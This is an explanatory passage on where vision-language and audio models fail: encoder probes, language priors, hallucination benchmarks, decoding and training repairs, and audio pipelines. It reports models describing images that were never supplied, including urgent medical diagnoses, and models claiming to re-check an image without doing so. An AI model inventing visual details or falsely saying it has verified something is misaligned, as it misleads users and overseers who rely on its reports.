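*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) interprets poor probe results more cautiously. It trains probes on averaged features from 14 encoders, including those of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and retrains each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure how well it could score by chance. When a probe scores no better than chance, the paper concludes only that this kind of probe recovered little, "not necessarily absent information".

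### Positions in scatter plots

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested position while avoiding the problem of the missing question. The researchers generated 768 scatter plots, each with 1 to 16 points on an 8-by-8 grid. Each point had its own combination of shape and colour, and the researchers trained a separate probe for each combination. The probe for the red square therefore always had to report where the red square was. The test plots used combinations of coordinates that did not appear in the training plots.

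The probes recovered the position every time from the encoders of Llama 3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B, but they did worse on the backbones, in a different way for each model.

- In LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy dropped sharply and didn't recover.
- In Llama 3.2, it rose from layer to layer but never reached the encoder's level. Because this model uses cross-attention, the curve probably shows visual information arriving at text positions rather than a loss.
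- In InternVL3, it stayed fairly high throughout.

The written answers followed a similar pattern. InternVL3 listed the coordinates of the points almost perfectly, even in crowded plots. Llama 3.2's score fell from 91 percent in the simplest plots to 20 percent in crowded ones, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 60 to 20 percent.

Tartaglini and colleagues then gave the models the correct coordinates as text. Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision became substantially better at answering questions about distances, averages and extreme values, which means that much of their difficulty was in extracting coordinates from the image. Because the encoder probes were also perfect, the main fault in these two models lies after the encoder. InternVL3 already read the coordinates well and, as expected, improved little.

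InternVL3's remaining errors arose after it had located the points. It could report where the points were, but it gave the wrong count for every plot with 16 points. After the model was fine-tuned on 100,000 chart questions, its counting score over all plots rose from 63.9 to 100 percent and its score on averages rose from 22.0 to 93.3 percent.

Correct coordinates don't help with every chart question. On plots with 16 to 128 points, they made all three models worse at judging correlations, clusters, curve types and outliers. For questions about a plot's overall shape, a long list of numbers may be harder to use than the picture.

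Tartaglini and colleagues suspect that the architecture has a basic limit, because none of the fine-tuned models answered everything correctly. Their results make this doubtful for the simple tasks, where the fine-tuned InternVL3 averaged 93.7 percent. Closed models already read single positions almost perfectly in 2025. GPT-5 scored 100 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6 percent, but nobody outside the companies can probe these models to see how they do it.

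### Readouts that need no labels

A readout without training avoids the problem of labels. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) used such readouts for five of its six tasks. In three of these, one image has a marked reference point and a second image has four marked points, A to D. The model must choose the point that corresponds to the reference, such as the same ear on another cat. To test the encoder alone, the researchers took the patch features at all five points and chose the option whose features had the highest cosine similarity to those of the reference.

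They applied this to models that each combine a different encoder with the Vicuna backbone and keep the encoder frozen in training, so the encoder inside each model was identical to the one they tested alone. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the four encoders. Only the depth readout required training.

| Task | Chance | DINOv2 alone | Model with DINOv2 | CLIP alone | Model with CLIP |
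|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of a similar object | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Same point in another view or light | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Part with the same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Same art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
| Which image shows a different object | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 |

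The complete models did worse than their encoders on every task, and often no better than chance. When Fu and colleagues gave the complete model built on CLIP a blank picture, its score changed by no more than about two points on four of the six tasks, so its answers on those tasks hardly depended on the picture. The models also chose some answer letters more often than others. The encoder accounts for part of the failure on one task, finding parts with the same function, where CLIP alone scored only 29.5 percent.

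The comparison still gives the encoder an easier task. The readout receives the coordinates of the five points, while the model must find small red circles in the picture and read the letters next to them. The model also receives both images stitched into one, which probably leaves fewer pixels for each. Newer models that accept separate images did somewhat better. Qwen-VL scored 43.0 percent on finding the different object, compared with 59.8 percent for DINOv2 alone.

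Fu and colleagues ran further tests to find the cause. They repeated the readouts on vectors from the connector and the layers of the backbone. Accuracy held up well on most tasks until the last layer, so the image tokens still contained the information. They also added as many as ten trainable vectors to the prompt and trained them on 1,000 examples. This helped very little, so a poorly worded question is unlikely to be the cause.

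In the third test, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the backbone separately, each time with the same 5,000 examples per task and 16.7 million trainable parameters. Training the backbone gave the largest improvement on most tasks, but it helped much less with finding the different object. This is better evidence than a probe because the complete model had to produce the right answer and all three components were trained on the same labels.

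After training, the backbone attended more to the marked points and their letters, and its answers were spread more evenly across the letters. So it may have learned to locate the marks and answer in the right form as much as to compare what was at the points.

### Blurring the part that matters

All these experiments compare what a model could know with what it writes. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, instead changed the picture and measured how much the output moved. Software located the object that a question mentions and blurred that region. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) then compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the original and the blurred picture:

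VSI = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / p_blur(w) )

The sum runs over the possible tokens w. The index is zero if the blur changes nothing. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and that of "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the VSI is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037

Zhang counted anything below 0.05 as insensitive, so this example would qualify. If "yes" fell to 0.6, the VSI would be 0.23.

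Zhang tested six open models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, on POPE, MMVP and HallusionBench, which has many charts and visual illusions. Between 40 and 97 percent of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark. The models responded more to the picture as a whole. In a test with Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the whole picture left only 6 percent of samples insensitive, compared with 41.5 percent for blurring the region.

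Zhang tested whether the encoders captured the blur, using 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B had been insensitive to it. Probes on the six models' own encoders told blurred from clean images with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79, but the models' most likely next token changed for only 2 to 11 percent of the images. Zhang reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between the probes' accuracy and the fraction of images for which the token changed.

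That subtraction overstates the gap because a probe scores 50 percent by chance, while a model unaffected by the blur changes 0 percent of its answers. If a probe detects the blur in a share s of cases and is right by chance in half of the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2 × accuracy − 1. The table applies this correction, with all figures in percent or percentage points.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Blur detected, without guessing | Answers changed | Reported gap | Corrected gap |
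|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4 | 46.8 | 2.4 | 71.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 52.8 | 6.0 | 70.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.1 | 48.2 | 8.4 | 65.6 | 39.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.2 | 44.4 | 6.0 | 66.1 | 38.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.9 | 57.8 | 10.8 | 68.0 | 47.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | 75.3 | 50.6 | 8.4 | 66.8 | 42.2 |

A substantial gap remains, but it doesn't measure how much evidence the model ignores. Zhang chose these images because Qwen3-VL-8B's output had barely changed on them, so its 2.4 percent is low by design. The blur was also harder to detect in these images than in those where Qwen3-VL-8B was sensitive, on which the same kind of probe reached 86 to 91 percent. The probe also only has to detect that something is blurred. A blurred bus is still recognizable, so a model can detect the blur and still correctly answer that there is a bus.

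Some blurs probably covered the wrong part of the image. In POPE's standard form, half of the questions name an object that isn't in the picture, yet the software found a region to blur for more than 97 percent of Zhang's POPE questions. If Zhang's sample had the same balance, the blur often fell on something unrelated to the question, and it should not have changed a correct "no".

Qwen2.5-VL-7B also endlessly repeated a meaningless token on 333 of the 500 POPE questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 141. Zhang excluded these faulty outputs from the accuracy figures but included them when counting insensitive samples.

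Answers that are insensitive to the regional blur are often correct. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5 percent of answers wrong in the fifth of samples where it was least sensitive, and none wrong in the most sensitive fifth. The pattern reversed on MMVP, with 15.0 percent wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25.0 percent in the most sensitive. Across all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, low sensitivity was associated with more errors in nine and fewer in the other nine, though many of the differences were small.

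The same samples tended to be insensitive across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang takes this as a sign that models with similarly trained encoders ignore the same evidence. It could also mean that some questions are easy to answer from the rest of the picture.

A sounder test edits the picture so that the correct answer changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) does this with classic visual illusions. Some edits reverse the correct answer and others leave it the same, so a model that uses the picture should change its answer only after the first kind. Many models kept their answer even when the edit had made it wrong. The paper lists several possible causes, including entangled image features and the language prior, and this test alone can't distinguish between them.

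### The likely source of error, task by task

A failure often can't be attributed to the connector or the backbone alone. If the image tokens encode a breed in a form that the backbone can't use, training either component might fix the mismatch. Of these studies, only the one by Fu and colleagues trained the components separately, and its results favour changing the backbone.

*Seeing but Not Believing* also suggests that some errors arise in the backbone. In its experiments, the deeper layers often attended to the right part of the picture even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting that part with a mask improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training, so these models were already capable of answering some of the questions they missed.

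| Task | Likely source of error | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds and bird species | The link between image tokens and names, after the encoder | Nobody tested whether more examples of breeds would fix it |
| Counting up to four objects | After the connector in BLIP-2; unclear in LLaVA-1.5 | The probes had 21,600 labelled scenes |
| Left, right, above and below | Unclear; in LLaVA-1.5 the encoder keeps more than the probes found | Averaged features and no question |
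| Reading positions in charts | After the encoder in Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision | The backbone probes are hard to compare across designs |
| Counting points in charts | Late in the backbone in InternVL3 | The evidence comes from simple generated plots |
| Matching marked points | Mainly the backbone; partly CLIP for parts with the same function | The encoder test supplied the coordinates |
| MMVP's image pairs | Partly the encoder, since changing it raised scores | Changes to the backbone's processing also raised a score |

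## How a perception error reaches the final answer

When the detail needed to answer a question is missing or weak in the image tokens, the backbone still generates an answer. This is usually the answer that would be most likely from the text alone, and it is as fluent as a correct one.

### The language prior fills the gap

Bayes' rule gives an idealised account of how the language prior and the picture combine:

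odds after the image = odds from the text × strength of the image evidence

Suppose that, from text alone, the odds are 99 to 1 that a chicken has two legs rather than three, and the picture shows a chicken with three. If the image features are 200 times more probable with three legs than with two, the odds for three legs become 200 to 99, a probability of 67 percent. If weaker evidence makes them only 10 times more probable, the odds are 10 to 99, a probability of 9 percent. The model then answers "two", although the features still favour three.

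The evidence can weaken at any stage of the pipeline. The wrong answer is the same in each case, so the answer alone doesn't show which stage caused it.

A strong prior is useful for most pictures. Three-legged chickens are very rare, so an apparent third leg in a blurred photograph is more likely to be a stick. Researchers who test models on altered pictures choose cases where the prior is wrong, so the error rates they find are much higher than we should expect on ordinary photographs.

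### Familiar subjects with one detail changed

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested the effect of the prior with altered pictures of familiar things. They made 1,392 images, a total that includes each picture at three sizes, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The table gives the average accuracy of five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

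| Subject | Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 |
| Game boards | A row or column added or removed | 2.3 |
| Car and shoe logos | An element such as a stripe changed | 6.1 |
| Flags | A star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3 |
| Optical illusions | Correct answer reversed in half of the images | 50.9 |

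The average over the seven subjects was 17.05 percent. The illusions raise this average because guessing scores 50 percent on their yes-or-no questions; without them, it is 11.4 percent. People working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 percent.

All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, so they knew the subjects, but they could have answered from prior knowledge without counting. On the altered pictures, 75.7 percent of their answers matched the usual number. When asked direct questions such as whether a five-legged animal had four legs, they were right only 25.1 percent of the time.

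Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.1 to 38.1 percent and lowered the share of answers that matched the prior from 75.7 to 35.1 percent. Other wrong answers rose by about 20 points, so this change seems to weaken the prior more than it strengthens the evidence. Even so, a linear probe on the encoders that Vo and colleagues tested scored 95.3 percent on leg counting, so much of the evidence was available there.

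The expectation can also come from the image itself. In the patterned grids, 43 percent of the answers matched the pattern in the surrounding cells. The researchers had invented these patterns, so the models could not have learned them from books or websites.

These figures describe models from 2025, and GPT-5 had similar problems. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, a hands-on test from June 2026, found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models had failed a year earlier. It still described the progress as modest.

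### Reversed illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. A model can correctly answer "the same size" by measuring the two central circles or by recalling the illusion. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, published in January 2026, distinguishes these two methods by making the central circles actually unequal. It also includes control pictures without the surrounding circles. The paper tests 15 models on 27 illusions.

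A model got credit for a picture only if it answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" correctly. The last column of the table shows the drop in accuracy on the illusions divided by the drop on the controls.

| Model | Classic illusion (%) | Changed illusion (%) | Control (%) | Changed control (%) | Ratio of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
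| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7 | 23.1 | 89.0 | 30.3 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

GPT-5 lost 87 points on the illusions but also 44 on the controls, so about half of its drop could come from differences it would have missed anyway. The rest suggests that it recalled the classic answer. The study attributes the Qwen models' errors mainly to weak visual processing, because their accuracy fell more on the controls than on the illusions. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smaller drop on the illusions is partly due to its score of 22 percent on the classic versions, which meant it could lose at most 22 points.

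When told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, the models made fewer errors of one kind but more of another. On illusions of size, the instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy on changed pictures by 64 points and lowered it on the originals by 84. The study's interpretation of the increase is that GPT-5 can detect the change when it stops relying on memory. But the instruction may have only switched its usual answer from "the same" to "different", which would raise one score and lower the other even if GPT-5 used the picture no better than before.

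### Questions about images that are not there

If a user forgets to attach a picture, the model has no image evidence and can rely only on its prior. It should point out that the picture is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about nonexistent images, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. More than 60 percent of the time on average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing doubt. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

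The invented details included licence plates and expiry dates. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Some diagnoses, such as a heart attack or skin cancer, would require urgent action. A failed upload could therefore produce a false alarm instead of an error message.

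Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard benchmarks. Four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average, partly through correct guesses. On MicroVQA, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8 percent without the images and 61.5 percent with them, so it kept 71 percent of its usual accuracy. After subtracting the 20 percent expected from guessing, the ratio is (43.8 − 20)/(61.5 − 20), or 57 percent, so more than half of its score above chance did not require the images.

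Cues in the questions probably account for much of the rest. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored all the leading multimodal models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

Benchmark builders often look for such cues by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower under this instruction than when given the same questions without being told the image was missing. This check can therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer from text alone.

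### How an early mistake gains support

In the chicken example with strong evidence, "three" has a probability of 67 percent, so software that samples from the probabilities will write "two" about a third of the time. When it does, the sentence "The chicken has two legs" becomes part of the context. If the model treats that sentence as evidence of 50 to 1 for two legs, the probability of three falls from 67 to 4 percent, even though the sentence came from the same picture and contains no new information.

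Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, measured this effect in ten open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering. They inserted one false sentence at the start of the reasoning, such as one giving the wrong colour for a cap, and let the model continue with the image still in its input. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one. As a control, they inserted a neutral sentence about examining the image.

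| Material | Correct after neutral sentence (%) | Correct after false sentence (%) | Followed the false sentence (%) | Correct after false sentence, with text instead of image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.3 | 49.8 | 46.0 | 86 |
| Charts | 96.0 | 69.1 | 19.8 | 79 |
| Mathematics problems shown as images | 93.6 | 77.6 | 14.3 | 87 |

The results varied widely between models. On photographs, Gemma-4-26B recovered from the false sentence 84 percent of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL 16 percent. Even on photographs for which a model had given its correct answer a probability above 99 percent, the average recovery rate was 47.5 percent, so weak evidence can't explain most of the failures.

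The last column covers questions that a model could answer from either an image or a written version of the same facts. On photographs, nine of the ten models recovered more often with the written version than with the image. A written description states the cap's colour, which makes the contradiction easier to find than in a picture.

Models that followed the false sentence still attended to the relevant object in the image, but their reasoning almost never included any doubt about the sentence. Adding "Looking at the image" to the false sentence made all ten models less likely to recover on photographs.

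Moving the sentence from the reasoning to the user's message raised Kimi-VL's recovery rate on photographs from 17 to 64 percent but lowered Gemma-4-26B's from 84 to 37 percent. A model that checks its own reasoning well may therefore still accept a user's false description.

The inserted sentences were not the models' own mistakes, which probably occur more often where the picture is unclear and would therefore be harder to correct. Berman and Deng (2025) studied mistakes that models made themselves in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*. In their test, a label on each coloured shape names the next shape to find, and the model must follow the labels for two to four steps. About 30 percent of the time, a wrong step leads to a label naming a shape that isn't in the picture. The missing shape should reveal the mistake, but Berman and Deng saw no model use it to go back and correct itself.

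Small error rates compound when a chain of reasoning depends on many visual facts. If each of ten facts is correct 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all ten are correct only about 60 percent of the time.

### Long reasoning that drifts from the image

Models that reason at length often write sentences such as "Let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether the models then actually re-examine the image. After a model had reasoned about one picture, the researchers swapped the picture for a similar one with a different correct answer, added a sentence about checking the image again, and let the model continue. They tested 15 open-weight models on 800 pairs of pictures.

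Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly when it received only the second picture, but 34.1 percent after the swap. Versions trained for long reasoning did worse than ordinary ones. Accuracy fell by 48.3 points in Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, compared with 17.9 points in Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct.

Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy returned to 85.4 percent when the request to check the image came from the user in a new message. The earlier reasoning was still in the context, so the length of that reasoning alone can't explain the failure. Shi and colleagues found that the user's request increased attention to the image far more than the model's own sentence did.

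Pictures don't normally change while a model is reasoning, so reusing earlier notes is often sensible. But the experiment shows that when the model says it is checking, it can't be relied on to catch a mistake in those notes.

*Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) cites several studies in which attention to the image declined as the reasoning grew longer. Osaka and colleagues, who had blocked access to the image during the answer, also replaced the image's stored vectors with those from another scene while Qwen2.5-VL-32B was counting objects of a certain colour. When they made the swap before the model had written down the relevant colours, its answers shifted towards the count in the other scene. Swaps made after that point had much less effect.

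A correct note can also lack information needed for the next question. Osaka and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly says a yellow star is in the lower left and must then count the green objects there. Its first answer doesn't mention the colours of those objects, so the model still needs the picture.

### Measuring object hallucination

Researchers introduced CHAIR in 2018 to measure hallucination in captions. It compares the objects in a caption with a list of those in the picture and produces two scores:

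CHAIR_I = false object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one false object / all captions

Suppose one caption names five objects, including a bench that isn't there, and another names three objects that are all present. CHAIR_I is 1/8, or 12.5 percent, and CHAIR_S is 1/2, or 50 percent.

A model can lower both scores by naming fewer objects. The caption "a street", for example, contains no false objects but leaves out almost everything visible. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) therefore also reports the descriptions' length and coverage, which is the share of visible objects they mention.

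POPE, from 2023, instead uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, so caption length doesn't matter. The first of its three parts picks absent objects at random, the second picks common ones, and the third picks objects that often appear with something in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a knife. The third part therefore most directly tests expectations about which objects belong together.

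Jing and colleagues gave LLaVA-7B's language model a written list of the objects in each picture instead of the picture. Accuracy on the third part of POPE rose from 85.1 to 99.7 percent. The list made the task easier, since the model only had to look for a word in it. Still, the result shows that the prior rarely causes an error on POPE when the evidence is clear.

Later tests cover more kinds of error. The table gives hallucination rates from *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), so lower is better.

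| Model | Existence of objects (%) | Attributes (%) | Relations (%) | All categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5 | 23.3 | 28.5 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.8 |

The overall error rates also include knowledge and instruction following. All three models had error rates above 85 percent in one instruction category, refusal, which raises their averages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025, had the lowest error rate for the existence of objects, so general capability does not predict this kind of error well.

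Questions about several pictures at once are harder. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1 percent accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 64.4 percent, followed by GPT-5 at 63.1 percent.

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these figures are not current error rates for their best systems. Tests of newer models mostly measure general visual accuracy. Roboflow reports average scores of 83.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 74.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 over five vision tasks. The errors include missed objects and wrong positions, so the scores can't be converted into hallucination rates.

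### Repairs during generation

Contrastive decoding changes how the software chooses each token. It is unrelated to the contrastive training of CLIP. The software runs the model twice, once with the real picture and once with a distorted one, and compares the probabilities of each possible token w:

score(w) = (1 + α) log p(w | image, text) − α log p(w | distorted image, text)

If the distorted picture contains no useful evidence, the second run reflects only the prior. In the chicken example, the odds for "three" then become

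prior odds × (image evidence)^(1 + α)

With α = 1, evidence of 10:1 counts as 100:1. The odds for three legs rise from 10:99 to 100:99, so the probability rises from 9 to 50 percent.

The method can only strengthen evidence that already affects the output. If the third leg has no effect, the evidence is 1 to 1 and stays 1 to 1. The method also strengthens misleading evidence. If a stick beside a normal chicken provides evidence of 10 to 1 for a third leg, the method raises the probability of a false "three" from 9 to 50 percent. The second run also adds computation for every token.

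Another approach increases attention to the image while the model writes. Lyu and colleagues tried two versions on InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B. The change in recovery from the false sentence ranged from −2.7 to +4.7 points. The small effect fits their finding that the models were already attending to the object.

They also added "Let me check this condition against the image" after the inserted sentence. On photographs, this raised recovery in all ten models by 2.0 to 15.1 points. But it also led some models to reject true statements. On charts, for example, Qwen3.6-35B lost about a fifth of its correct answers when the inserted sentence was true.

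### Preference training

Preference training changes the model's parameters, so it can alter both the prior and how the model uses the image. The model receives a picture with two answers, one accurate and one containing a false detail. A common form of the loss is

−log σ(β (g − b))

Here g is the change in the log-probability of the good answer since training began, b is the same change for the bad answer, and β sets the scale. At the start, g and b are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47 when g is 2 and b is −3.

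*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) applies preference training to hallucination in vision-language models, and *Reasoning Matters* (2026) applies it to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Both use CHAIR-type measures. A model can reduce the preference-training loss by becoming less likely to mention unusual objects in any picture, without relying more on the image. A lower CHAIR score is therefore convincing only if coverage does not fall.

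Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of training models on written demonstrations instead of pairs of answers. The reasoning in these demonstrations begins with a false sentence, which is then checked against the picture and corrected. A control group of models trained on the same questions with true sentences.

| Model | Recovery before training (%) | After control training (%) | After training on corrections (%) |
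|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.1 | 69.6 | 88.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 70.3 | 58.8 | 85.2 |

The improvement carried over to false sentences that began with "Looking at the image", which the models had not seen in training. Accuracy after true sentences stayed above 93 percent. But the new test questions came from the same three datasets. The false sentence was also always at the start of the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would correct their own mistakes later in the reasoning.

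Training on one kind of input also has limits for safety, because refusal behaviour learned on text may carry over imperfectly to other inputs.

### Cropping and zooming

A model with image tools can crop or enlarge part of a picture and process the result as a new image. This changes the visual input so that a small detail covers more patches.

On the altered pictures of familiar things, Vo and colleagues found that such tools raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 23.2 to 25.1 percent. The model used them for just 29.7 percent of the questions, as one would expect when a strong prior makes the answer seem certain. If the whole gain came from those questions, accuracy on them rose by about 6 points.

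Cropping more often would not fix every error. In the same study, resizing the pictures made little difference, so many of the altered details were already large enough to detect. Removing the background helped far more, but the researchers chose what to keep. A model has to find the relevant region itself, and a wrong crop can remove the evidence it needs.

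## Speech and sound

Most models that accept audio have the same parts as those that accept images: an encoder, a connector and a language model. A recording contains other sounds besides words, but the words alone often suggest a plausible answer. A model can transcribe a sentence perfectly and still fail to detect that the speaker is angry.

### A ten-second clip, step by step

An audio recording is stored as a waveform, a long list of air-pressure measurements. Speech models commonly use 16,000 measurements a second, so ten seconds of audio gives 160,000 numbers. This rate can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz, so some detail in music and hissing sounds is lost before any neural network processes the recording.

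The software then computes a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Every hundredth of a second, it measures the energy in a set of frequency bands, often 128. The result for this clip is 1,000 columns of 128 numbers.

Many audio models take their encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. Its first layers halve the number of spectrogram columns, and attention layers then exchange information across the clip. For ten seconds of speech, the encoder outputs 500 vectors, or 50 a second. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* that a text token takes about 320 milliseconds to say, so the words in those ten seconds correspond to only about 31 text tokens.

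Connectors for audio therefore usually shorten the sequence. The connector in *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) merges between two and eight consecutive vectors, depending on the encoder, which leaves 6.25 to 12.5 audio tokens a second. Merging every four of Whisper's vectors, for example, reduces 50 vectors a second to 12.5 tokens, so an hour-long recording takes 45,000 tokens instead of 180,000. Each token then covers 80 milliseconds, which can include parts of two speech sounds, so the connector has to preserve their order.

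The backbone receives the 125 audio tokens and the user's question, then generates the answer one token at a time, as it does for images.

### What different encoders learn to keep

Whisper learned to transcribe speech. "Great, another delay" has the same transcript whether the speaker is pleased or sarcastic, so the training loss doesn't directly reward the encoder for recording the difference. The encoder may still retain tone of voice, just as CLIP may retain details that captions leave out.

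Other encoders specialize in sound events such as barking dogs and car horns. One of the best known, BEATs, was trained on unlabelled audio of many kinds, according to *Towards General Auditory Intelligence*, a survey of audio models by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025). Developers have also trained encoders directly on labels for sound events. This training rewards telling a siren from a drill, but not recognizing what someone is saying.

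A neural codec compresses a recording into a short series of vectors, from which a decoder rebuilds the waveform. The training loss measures how much the rebuilt sound differs from the original, so the encoder has to keep the pitch of a voice and the background noise, even if a description would omit them. But this training does little to give similar vectors to sounds with similar meanings, so the later parts of the model may have more to learn.

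SALMONN, an audio model from 2023, combines two encoders, Whisper and BEATs, because neither is good at both speech and general sound. Its connector, a version of the Q-Former, processes the clip in short windows. Wang and colleagues note that there is still no standard encoder for all kinds of audio.

For its Spark-Audio model, the company iFlytek instead extended the training of a single encoder, as the *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes. In the first stage, the software hides parts of a recording, and the encoder learns to predict a code for each hidden moment. To make the code, a frozen speech recognizer processes the complete recording and produces a vector z for that moment. A fixed random matrix A transforms z, and the code is the number k of the nearest vector in a fixed random list:

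code = the k that minimizes ‖norm(Az) − norm(cₖ)‖

Here cₖ is the kth vector in the list, and "norm" scales a vector to length one. This stage used up to 13 million hours of audio and needed no transcripts. The encoder then trained on 1.3 million hours of transcribed speech. In the last stage, some targets were transcripts and others were sentences about sound events or about the speaker's age, gender or emotion, such as "The speaker is a young adult."

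### Transcription and captioning as alignment tasks

Speech recognition is a convenient way to train a new connector because each word in a transcript corresponds to a particular stretch of sound, and the words come in the same order as the sounds. An image caption, by contrast, may mention only a few of the things in a picture. During training, the model receives a recording and learns to write the transcript, with the usual next-token loss.

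*FireRedAudio* (2026) describes a first stage of this kind, which uses 180 billion tokens of speech-recognition data. It trains only the connector and keeps the encoder and backbone frozen so that errors from the untrained connector can't disrupt them. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a model specialized for transcription, whose developers also froze the encoder but trained the connector and backbone together on about 20 million hours of data, mostly for speech recognition.

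Training on transcripts rewards the model only for recognizing the words. Audio captioning partly fills this gap with targets such as "A woman speaks sarcastically beside a busy road." To predict this caption, the model has to use the speaker's tone and the traffic noise. Captioning only helps in this way when the captions mention such details and are correct.

The *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* (2026) describes MOSS-Audio, an open model that combines both tasks. Its developers trained the encoder from scratch on transcription, speech translation and captioning. The encoder has about 600 million parameters and produces 12.5 vectors per second of audio. Each of its attention layers covers at most eight seconds of sound, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the recording, and the backbone has to connect sounds that are further apart.

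One connector converts the encoder's final vectors, and a second adds features from earlier encoder layers to the first layers of the backbone, as in DeepStack. The developers expect the earlier encoder layers to retain rhythm, timbre and short sounds better than the final layer does. This is plausible, but Qwen3-VL-8B hardly depended on similar features for images, so including these features doesn't prove that the finished model uses them.

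The software also inserts a time marker after every 25 audio tokens, so the backbone receives "2" after two seconds, "4" after four, and so on. Without these markers, the backbone would have to infer when a sound occurred from its position in the sequence.

The pretraining samples were 30 percent speech recognition, 40 percent captioning and 30 percent plain text. The first stage left out the plain text and mainly trained the connectors, and the second trained the whole model. Other models generated most of the training targets. For transcripts, the developers ran several speech recognizers and discarded recordings on which the recognizers disagreed. This removes many mistakes, but not those that all the recognizers make.

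The 8-billion-parameter version that reasons before answering averaged 71.1 percent on four tests of general audio understanding, compared with 67.9 percent for Qwen3-Omni-30B and 79.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Words and tone of voice

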